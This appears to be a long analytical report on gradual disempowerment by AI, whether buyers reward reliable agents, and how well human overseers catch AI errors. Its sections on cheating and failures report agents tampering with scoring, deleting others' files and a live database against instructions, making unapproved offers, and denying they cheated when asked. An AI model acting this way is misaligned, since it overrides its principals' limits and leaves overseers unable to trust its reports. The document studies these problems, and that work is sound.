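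If AI can do nearly all of this work more cheaply, companies and governments will lose these reasons to look after people. Duvenaud expects goods and services to become much cheaper at first, perhaps for a long time, so this need not feel like a disaster even as people have less and less say in what the economy produces. He worries more about a later stage, when machines and people compete for something scarce, such as land or energy.

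### A bank that keeps its loan officers

Suppose three banks use the same software to assess small business loans, and each pays an officer $20 per application to check the result. The software gets 2% of applications wrong, a wrong decision costs the bank $5,000, and the officer catches half of the mistakes. She therefore saves the bank

0.02 × 0.5 × $5,000 = $50

per application, and all three banks keep her.

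The vendor then improves the software until it gets only 0.2% wrong. The officer now saves $5 per application and still costs $20. Two of the banks drop the sign-off, cut their fees by the $15 they gain, and answer applicants in a minute instead of a day. If the third bank keeps its officers, it must either match the lower fees and earn $1.5 million a year less on 100,000 applications, or lose customers. Like a developer in the race game, it does better by following its competitors and dropping the sign-off too.

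Nobody has behaved badly here. Borrowers get cheaper and faster loans, and the banks make fewer mistakes than they did when the software was worse and officers checked it. But the officer could also refuse to carry out a policy she thought was wrong, and she was one of the people who could have kept the bank lending if the software had to be switched off. Neither appears in the calculation. After a few years without officers, the bank could still switch off the software, but doing so would also stop it from making loans.

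Companies may also stop training people for work they expect to automate, which makes automation harder to avoid. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. The process could begin before AI can work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that people will probably first have to compete against teams of humans and AI. If those teams work faster but their human members let the AI shape their values, work could drift away from what people care about even while people nominally still do it.

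### Why reliability makes this worse

Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to pay for control because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes. But this only gives companies a reason to pay for the kind of control that prevents mistakes. In the example, the officer is worth her $20 only while the software gets at least 0.8% of applications wrong, since

$20 ÷ (0.5 × $5,000) = 0.008

Once the software is better than that, every improvement strengthens the case for dropping her, so the market that was supposed to supply human control would remove it.

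The officer may also get worse at her job. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe this as "oversight degrades the overseer". They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that operators of automated systems lose practice at the skills they need when the automation fails. If the officer's skills declined until she caught only a quarter of the mistakes, the bank would drop her once the error rate fell below 1.6%, and her poor record would make the decision look sensible. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related problem, "oversight saturation", in which agents produce more work than people can review. This can begin long before a failure reveals it.

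Company law may not stop this. American corporations generally need human directors, and Delaware, where many large ones are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person. But Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, argues that directors could meet their duties with very little checking if the software was better than their staff, just as nobody expects an accountant to redo a calculator's sums by hand. He imagines a tax preparation company whose software keeps up with the tax code by itself. The directors might only have to make sure that it was up to date and still more accurate than human specialists.

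That comparison is fair for arithmetic, where people agree on the right answer. It is less reassuring when the software decides whom a bank should serve, because a system can very reliably pursue a goal that people would like to reconsider.

### How one loss leads to another

People who lose influence at work may be unable to regain it through politics. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies made rich by AI could use their money to lobby governments and shape public opinion, much as tobacco companies did for decades.

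Even a policy that successfully replaced people's lost wages could weaken their influence over the government. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone a generous income, people would depend on the government instead of employers, while the government would no longer depend on people's taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which are funded largely by revenue from sources such as oil and often have less reason to listen to their citizens.

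Duvenaud thinks governments might then restrict political freedom. If 30% or 40% of people had no job and plenty of time to protest, he argues, a state that allowed as much disruption as democracies do today might collapse. Governments now also have to let people move around freely because they need workers to get to their jobs, and that reason would disappear.

### When a few people control obedient AI

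A government that wants to crush its opponents usually needs thousands of people to help, and some of them may refuse. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. AI that reliably followed orders would remove this protection.

A dictator's surveillance system could have a working off switch, a well-informed operator and a human clearly in charge. Nguyen (2026), in *Who May Command?*, calls this "obedient tyranny" and therefore argues that control is legitimate only if people can limit, watch and stop the machine, and the public can challenge and remove whoever commands it.

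These conditions can conflict. To keep agents under control, a government might want logs of everything they do, an identity attached to each action, and the power to halt any system anywhere. A dictator would want the same tools, so the proposals for emergency shutdown powers and close monitoring of computing carry a danger even if the people who first hold the powers use them well. Nguyen would open the tools to independent checks and legal challenge, and never let a single company, ministry or alliance hold them all.

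In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson guesses that a future in which a few people hold extreme power is about ten times as likely as one in which everyone loses power even though developers have solved the technical problem of aligning AI. He accepts that power could become this concentrated without a coup, if owners and officials let competition continue unchecked and everyone else became unnecessary.

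### Keeping people able to take over

A society can't respond to a loss of influence it hasn't noticed. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. They also suggest tracking how complicated laws become and how much courts and security forces rely on AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces might give up control in steps too small to detect, and suggests using long-running studies and forecasting methods to find the trend before it does much harm.

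*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) would build such a measure into the AI itself. It defines a person's power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, and proposes systems that try to increase this power and distribute it fairly. But it leaves out people's ability to influence one another, which is most of politics.

Governments could also limit what companies hand over to AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems can own, and taxing AI revenue to subsidize human work. *How to Count AIs* (2026) adds that voters could keep AI out of critical sectors or let AI-run corporations grow only as they build a record of trustworthiness.

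A legal duty to keep the loan officers would solve the third bank's problem, because its rivals would have to pay the $20 too. But each bank could still save most of the money by having its officer spend only a minute on each application. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits like this to work mainly as stopgaps, since the more value a rule makes companies forgo, the more they gain by evading it. Countries that adopt strict limits could also fall behind countries that don't.

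It may be cheaper to keep some human capacity in reserve. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do their work without AI, and that employers rotate them between assisted and unassisted tasks. Suppose it costs the bank $100 to assess an application by hand, and its officers do this for one application in twenty. The average cost is

0.05 × $100 = $5

per application, a quarter of the cost of checking them all. The bank would keep a few people who could train others in an emergency and notice if the software's judgment had drifted. It would still be at a $5 disadvantage, though, so a regulator or insurer would probably have to require the practice.

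Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, looks at the rules under which large numbers of agents work together. The agents in the OpenAI incident developed conventions and a division of labor that nobody had planned. Törnberg wants people to set the purposes and acceptable risks for such groups and leave the agents to work out the details. He proposes seven principles, some of which adapt familiar institutions to the ways agents differ from people:

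- An identifiable person or organization answers for each agent, because an agent that someone can copy or replace may have no reputation to protect.
- Agents that check one another's work come from different operators and, if possible, different families of models. Ten copies of one model may all make the same mistake.
- People can challenge a decision and get an independent review.

Törnberg would test rules like these by giving different rules to matched groups of agents and comparing the results. He has started with MoltJournal, a scientific journal for research agents that applies five of the principles. Such experiments could show which rules help agents catch errors or stop them from cheating. They would reveal less about whether a company would keep the better rules if a competitor made more money with looser ones, which is what worries Kulveit and colleagues.

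### Can owners and voters keep their power?

Davidson doubts that people would become economically powerless just because they stopped earning wages. Income would go to the owners of capital, who would still be people. AI could invest their money for them, and if AI systems somehow earned money for themselves, governments could tax it heavily. *How to Count AIs* also points out that people could still vote. Davidson accepts that wealth would become much more concentrated, since few people own much capital.

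Duvenaud replies that ownership and formal power have failed to protect people before. English aristocrats owned the land and had political connections but largely missed out on the wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Kings once held enormous power and ended up as figureheads. The comparison with kings is weaker than it sounds, because the English monarchy lost much of its power in open conflict, through a civil war and a revolution.

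A better reply is that legal rights depend on a government willing to enforce them. Someone who loses their savings today can usually still work. Someone who lives entirely on dividends or state payments has no fallback, and the government may not need anything from them. Duvenaud admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for how people would lose even a small share of the new wealth.

### When delegation helps people get what they want

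Davidson also objects to treating every decision handed to AI as a loss. People are often selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned AI's decisions might serve them better than their own. Chin and colleagues' goal-based definition of control allows for this.

Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has yet shown alignment can make oversight unnecessary. They also warn that developers train systems partly on users' approval, so if tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, a system could learn to write confident summaries that discourage them from looking closer.

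Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish helpful delegation from permanent loss of control. People may still have meaningful control if they keep the right to decide, a way to replace the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. A bank without loan officers could meet these conditions if it could rewrite its lending policy and switch vendors, and if a regulator could overrule it. But if every vendor relied on the same model and nobody knew how to assess a loan, the right to switch would give the bank little control.

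Davidson adds that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with help from better AI. *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* describes hoping that future aligned AI will solve the problem as one way researchers avoid thinking about it. Waiting makes sense if people can reverse the early steps, but less so if those steps weaken the voters, workers and officials who would have to reverse them.

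### Has anyone seen it happen?

No country has replaced most human labor with AI, so nobody has observed the later steps that the argument predicts. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes the theory for including only the feedback that makes things worse. People who expect to lose their jobs or influence will organize, and may cause major political conflict before the technology they fear arrives. Duvenaud allows for resistance but predicts that governments would suppress it, which is a further claim about politics that needs its own evidence.

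The early signs are suggestive at best. In 2025 Albania appointed an AI system called Diella as a government minister. Diella had started as a chatbot that helped people use online services. *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup*, by one of the original paper's authors, discusses the appointment under the heading of governance by AI. The appointment shows that a government was willing to put AI in a prominent position, but it provides little evidence about who makes the decisions.

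Rentier states are a closer comparison because they show what can happen when a government doesn't need its citizens' money. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. That suggests strong institutions can survive the loss of one kind of dependence, although Norway still needed its people as workers, officials and soldiers.

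## Do buyers and investors reward reliable AI?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect unreliable AI to lose customers, while Kulveit and colleagues fear that reliable AI will push people out of decisions. Both predictions depend on buyers being able to tell how reliable a system is and spending accordingly. If buyers do this, developers have a commercial reason to fix agents that make mistakes or cheat. Otherwise, the pressure to fix them has to come from courts, regulators or someone else.

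### Accuracy and reliability

Suppose two agents each process 60% of a firm's invoices correctly. One gets every domestic invoice right and every foreign one wrong, so the firm can send the foreign ones to a person. The other has a 60% chance of getting any given invoice right, so the firm can't tell which ones to check. A test that runs each task once would give both agents the same score.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure this difference. Narayanan is also an author, so the study comes partly from the two best-known advocates of relying on markets. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided them into twelve measures:

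- Consistency: whether the agent gets the same result each time, in a similar way and at a similar cost.
- Robustness: whether it still works when a tool fails, a data format changes or someone rewords the request.
- Predictability: whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and whether it can tell its good answers from its bad ones.
- Safety: how often it breaks rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and how much harm that could do.

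To measure the consistency of results, they ran each task five times and calculated

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that solves a task in three runs out of five scores 0.04, and one that solves it in four scores 0.36. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, but so does one that always fails. The agent that can't handle foreign invoices would therefore be perfectly consistent, while the unpredictable one would score about 0.04. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

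The researchers tested 15 models, released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA, a set of 165 tasks, required web browsing and work with files. τ-bench simulated airline customer service, including refunds and cancellations.

In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, but reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. Newer models broke fewer rules and were better at estimating how often they would be right, but on GAIA they were no better at telling *which* answers were wrong.

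Reliability's lag behind accuracy looks smaller when measured by how much is left to fix. The most accurate agent had an error rate of 20.0%, about three quarters lower than the least accurate agent's 83.3%. Its shortfall in reliability was 0.15, about half the other's 0.31. An agent can also raise its reliability score by failing consistently. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 for consistent results, while an agent that solved three times as many tasks scored 0.55, though few buyers would prefer the less accurate one.

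In *New Paper*, their summary of an earlier draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan expect each tenfold cut in agents' unreliability to be as hard as the one before. They therefore don't believe a straight-line projection, which they acknowledge would make agents fully reliable in three years. They also think an agent working alone on high-stakes tasks would need to be right 99.9% to 99.999% of the time before its inconsistency stopped mattering.

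All three developers scored about the same, so a dissatisfied customer had little to gain by switching. Either the problem is technically hard or customers haven't made it worth solving, and the study doesn't show which.

### Results for newer models

Later tests suggest that buyers now have more choice, at least for some kinds of work. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average success, at 58.3%, but second on its estimated chance of succeeding 20 times in a row, at 46.9%. Roughly four fifths of its successes therefore came on tasks it solves nearly every time. Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, but its estimated chance of 20 straight successes was only 17.6%. It might suit a programmer who can keep trying until something works, but it would be a poor choice for issuing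 refunds overnight.

*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests models on long sequences of requests to business software. The best models scored only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points lower when they had to succeed on all five runs than when their results were averaged. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, scored 26.3 points lower. For structured work like this, a company can apparently get more consistent results by paying for a better model.

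The gap is still wide in office work, which is less structured. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra solved 84.0% of 94 repeated tasks at least once in three runs, but only 50.0% every time. In half of the 32 tasks it solved on some runs but not others, the agent did something the task prohibited during a failed run. One agent made an advertiser an offer that nobody had approved, which could cost an employer much more than an unfinished task.

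Ordinary rankings may not help a buyer avoid such problems. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested models on the same tasks with and without realistic hazards. The five models that did best without hazards fell from 92.9% to 46.3% when hazards were added. GPT-6 Astra moved from fifth place to first, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash dropped from a tie for third to eighth. Most of the loss came from tasks the models could no longer solve on any attempt, so part of what customers experience as unreliability is an inability to handle messy conditions.

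### How often agents cheat

An agent that finishes every job may still be unreliable if it finishes some of them by cheating. On December 1, 2026, the AI security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures cheating across 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without filing a report.

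Models differ greatly. The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), published by the Ukrainian site InternetUA.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
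| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a buyer can't pick a developer and trust everything it sells. A low average can also hide a high rate in one scenario. A model that cheated in 20% of runs of one scenario, and never in the other 24, would average 0.8%, but the 20% would matter a lot to a company whose work resembled that scenario.

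Gray Swan has a conflict of interest much like the one licensed verifiers would face. It has raised $40 million, and the users of its security platform include OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers that did best. However, it keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, and it says it publishes every result.

A buyer might sensibly care about a deleted file, because cheating on small jobs may be a warning about bigger ones. Cawley (2026) makes this point in its headline, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. InternetUA mentions Anthropic research from August in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

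The tracker is too new for sales to show whether buyers care about cheating. Even in a year, sales may be hard to interpret, because the seven models that cheated least all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also make some of the most capable models. A company that buys from them may just want the best performance. Gemini 3.8 Flash is a more useful case because it tied for third on the clean tasks but cheated more than any other model in the table. If companies that knew this kept using it for work nobody checks, that would be good evidence against market discipline.

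Public grades can influence buyers. After Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades for restaurants in 1998, restaurants with good grades earned more, and hygiene scores rose. Researchers still disagree about whether fewer people got food poisoning. But the county made the grades compulsory and put them where customers would see them, and diners were protecting their own health.

### What customers and investors have done

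Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people around the world in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. This is weak evidence about what people will buy, since they can dislike errors and still choose the cheaper or more impressive product.

An anonymous reader's comment under the *New Paper* summary describes how the problem unfolds in retail. An agent gets 85% right in a demonstration and looks ready to use, but then it gives the same customer different answers on different days, and the project quietly stalls. This is only one comment, but if it is typical, buyers do punish unreliable agents, though only after buying them.

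A better-documented case is Replit, whose coding agent deleted a customer's live database in July 2025 despite instructions not to touch it. After the customer complained publicly, Replit's chief executive apologized within days, and the company began separating test databases from live ones. Market discipline worked here much as Narayanan and Kapoor describe, since the failure was visible, it was obvious who was responsible, and the fix came quickly. Investors seem not to have minded the failure much, as they put $250 million into Replit that September at a valuation of $3 billion.

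Customers may also stay because switching is difficult. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. The company still reported keeping about 97% of its subscription business in the following months. A company that has built its work around one developer's AI agents could find it just as hard to switch, although many AI products let customers change the underlying model fairly easily.

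Demand for reliability also depends on whether anyone checks the output. Rabanser and colleagues note that coding assistants spread widely despite their mistakes because programmers review the code. The same error rate would be unacceptable in an agent that issues refunds without review. Buyers should therefore demand more reliability as they remove human reviewers, and even more as insurers exclude AI losses from coverage.

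Some of the demand for reliable AI may go to products other than models. Gray Swan sells software that stops agents from breaking a company's rules, and the $40 million it has raised suggests that investors expect customers to pay for it. Such software would improve control without rewarding the developers of reliable models, since a company could buy a less reliable model and add the software.

Evidence about investors in AI developers themselves is mixed. A group of "values-led investors" supported Anthropic in its court case against the Pentagon. But The Straits Times blamed investor pressure for the company's short wait before using new models in its research. Anthropic's warning to prospective shareholders about uninsurable disasters doesn't show whether investors reward reliability, because companies selling shares have to disclose serious risks whether or not anyone asks.

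### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US Defense Department is the clearest case of a large buyer objecting to a developer's safety conditions. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

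In February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk. That label more often goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). It allows the Pentagon to remove Claude from its own systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work, so Anthropic stood to lose more than one contract.

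The Pentagon used two legal powers to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reported that in August a federal judge in California found one of the designations to be "unlawful retaliation". On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

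In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority applied a law covering the risk that someone will manipulate a product's design to deny or disrupt its use. The judges noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the department had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing military operation, which left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The majority rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim because, in its view, the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

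A federal appeals court ruled that the US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to block work the Pentagon considered authorized (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). CCIA, a technology trade association, calls the ruling troubling and worries about the uncertainty it creates for other contractors (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

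The designation that the appeals court upheld remains in force for now. On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

For the Pentagon, this was a dispute about reliability. A commander who can't predict when software will refuse an order has less control over it, and one can reasonably argue that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how to use a lawful weapon. But the restrictions also protected people outside the contract, such as Americans the government might watch. Buyers who reward reliability are rewarding systems that do what they want, and what they want could include removing limits that protect everyone else.

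The case is weaker evidence about ordinary customers. A bank that dislikes a developer's terms can buy from someone else, but it can't declare a threat to national security and forbid its suppliers to use the developer's products. The dispute also shows that a developer will sometimes give up a large customer to keep its safety conditions.

### Failures that buyers don't notice

Customers soon notice a wrong refund or a deleted database, but they may not notice cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined how often models broke the rules of its tests unprompted. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five models did so on hacking tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. AISI treats its figures as minimums because the AI model it used to detect cheating may have missed some. A customer who asks an agent whether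 it followed the rules could easily get a false answer, and would need access to the agent's logs to check.

Sometimes the buyer benefits from an AI agent's misconduct. If an agent misleads a firm's suppliers to get lower prices, the suppliers lose money and the firm sees an agent that negotiates well. Even a firm that reads every log might be slow to complain. Market demand could then reward deception, and the suppliers would have to rely on the law.

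Buyers are even less likely to notice failures during a developer's own tests, and outside evaluators may miss them too. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rising costs and the pace of development are making it harder for evaluators to keep up. OpenAI's paying customers lost nothing in the Hugging Face break-in. They might still leave for fear that OpenAI's products would do the same to them, or to avoid the association, but only if they heard about the incident.

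### Which data would settle the question

The most useful records would be developers' renewal rates, by customer and model, for the months before and after July 21, when OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI's customers left faster than similar customers of other developers, after accounting for prices and new releases, then buyers punish even failures that don't harm them. If they left only after failures in their own work, then the market disciplines developers only for failures that affect their customers.

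Researchers could find out what buyers will pay for by taking a sample of large AI contracts and counting how many set a minimum success rate over repeated runs, give the customer access to logs, or require the developer to report incidents in its own testing. They could then check whether customers paid more for these terms. To study investors, they could look at the conditions attached to funding rounds and, once a developer's shares trade publicly, compare how far the price moves after a safety failure and after a delayed release.

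An experiment would be better than any of these. A cloud company that sells many developers' models could show Gray Swan's cheating rates to a random half of its business customers and compare what the two halves buy. Both halves would be choosing from the same models, so a difference in purchases could be attributed to the rates even if the most honest models were also the most capable. If the customers who saw the rates bought less of Gemini 3.8 Flash than the other half, part of the problem would be that buyers lack information, and requiring developers to publish such figures could fix that part fairly cheaply.

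## Can human overseers catch an AI system's mistakes?

Buyers often can't see an agent's mistakes or cheating, so someone has to examine its work more closely. Laws such as the EU AI Act assign that job to a human overseer. The assumption is that a competent person with the power to overrule a system will usually notice when it is wrong.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 such policies and argues that people are bad at the oversight they require. Police officers in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct about three times as often as they were. American judges do overrule software that predicts whether a defendant is a risk, but often to detain people it recommended releasing.

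Green's second claim is that requiring an overseer helps justify the use of flawed systems. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court let judges use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, partly because a judge could always disagree with it. Green argues that if people have to keep overruling a piece of software, the agency should fix it or stop using it. This argument depends on the first claim, since a flawed tool with a good overseer could still be useful. Green also reports an exception to the first claim in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

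### Why a reviewer can lower accuracy

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the arrangements, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as oversight laws require. On average, the combination performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone.

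The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. Where people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. One of the research teams in the review ran the same experiment on different tasks, with an equally accurate AI each time:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
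| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment.

Simple arithmetic shows how a reviewer can do harm. Suppose the bank's loan officer still catches half of the mistakes when its software gets 2% of applications wrong, but also overturns 1% of the correct decisions. She fixes

0.02 × 0.5 = 1.0%

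of all decisions and spoils

0.98 × 0.01 = 0.98%

so her work changes almost nothing. If the software's error rate falls to 0.2%, she fixes 0.1% and spoils about 1%, and the bank ends up with more than five times as many mistakes as the software would make by itself.

The meta-analysis counts every mistake equally, as most of the experiments did, so it can't show whether overseers stop the rare mistake that would kill someone. An overseer who does that might still be worth having even if she slightly lowers average accuracy.

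### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers prevent discrimination, as the AI Act expects them to. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people do sums and play a game that involved repaying money. They used the results to train models that predicted how well an applicant would perform. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair, earning more if they chose well.

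About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third got advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from a model that favored men and Germans. The researchers told them which kind of model they had.

The professionals followed the discriminatory model as often as the fair one. Those without AI tended to favor women, while those with the discriminatory model tended to disfavor women and Italians. The fair model removed the gender gap but not the nationality bias.

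These overseers often overruled the model, partly to suit their own preferences. Even when its advice clearly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, though most would have earned more by always following the advice. In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for guidance on when to override the model. The Commission's own summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), calls for replacing reliance on individual overseers with a system that monitors outcomes and corrects both human and AI bias.

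All of this evidence comes from older systems. The Joint Research Centre used random forests, a fairly simple statistical technique, and the experiments in the meta-analysis predate today's agents.

### Doctors with a language model

Newer experiments show much the same pattern. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

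The sources helped when the model was right and hurt when it was wrong. When a physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician abandoned the right answer in 15 of 23 cases if a source seemed to support the model, but in only 2 of 25 if none did. The study's figures also imply that the model alone was right on 168 of the 192 questions that three physicians rated, or 87.5%. The physicians would probably have scored higher by accepting all its answers.

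In a randomized trial summarized in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors did better with AI whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own, but they did not clearly outperform the AI working alone.

### How often people approve without looking

An agent may ask for permission dozens of times while it works. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of these requests, and the company later put the figure at 97%. Most requests are harmless, so these rates alone are weak evidence that users approve without checking. But users rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans, so they seem to pay more attention when there are fewer decisions and each one matters.

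Other evidence suggests that many people don't read the requests carefully. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 users said they did, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make the requests go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had approved everything in advance, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do.

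People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic data in which new users let the agent run without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they have switched from approving every step to intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the figures don't show whether they intervene at the right moments. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue more than trust.

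Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

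Anthropic was arguing for that automated check, which is part of a product it sells. The testers also worked in a practice environment, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer whose own database was at risk. Even so, 5% is very low for commands that were meant to be obviously dangerous.

### What helps reviewers find mistakes

Giving reviewers more evidence seems to help. Sometimes each of an agent's actions is acceptable but together they break the user's rules, for example if an agent that may share only totals copies full invoices into a file and later shares the file. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about requests like these, using one of four displays:

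| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's rules and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

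The difference between the last two displays could be chance, but the overall improvement is large. Reviewers also took about twice as long per decision, and they still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests with the best display. The task was also easier than real work because half of the requests were unsafe. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did.

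Explanations have a weaker record. Vaccaro and colleagues found that they made no significant difference on average. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the display of a web-browsing agent and tested it with 12 people. They found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. In an earlier round, people who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

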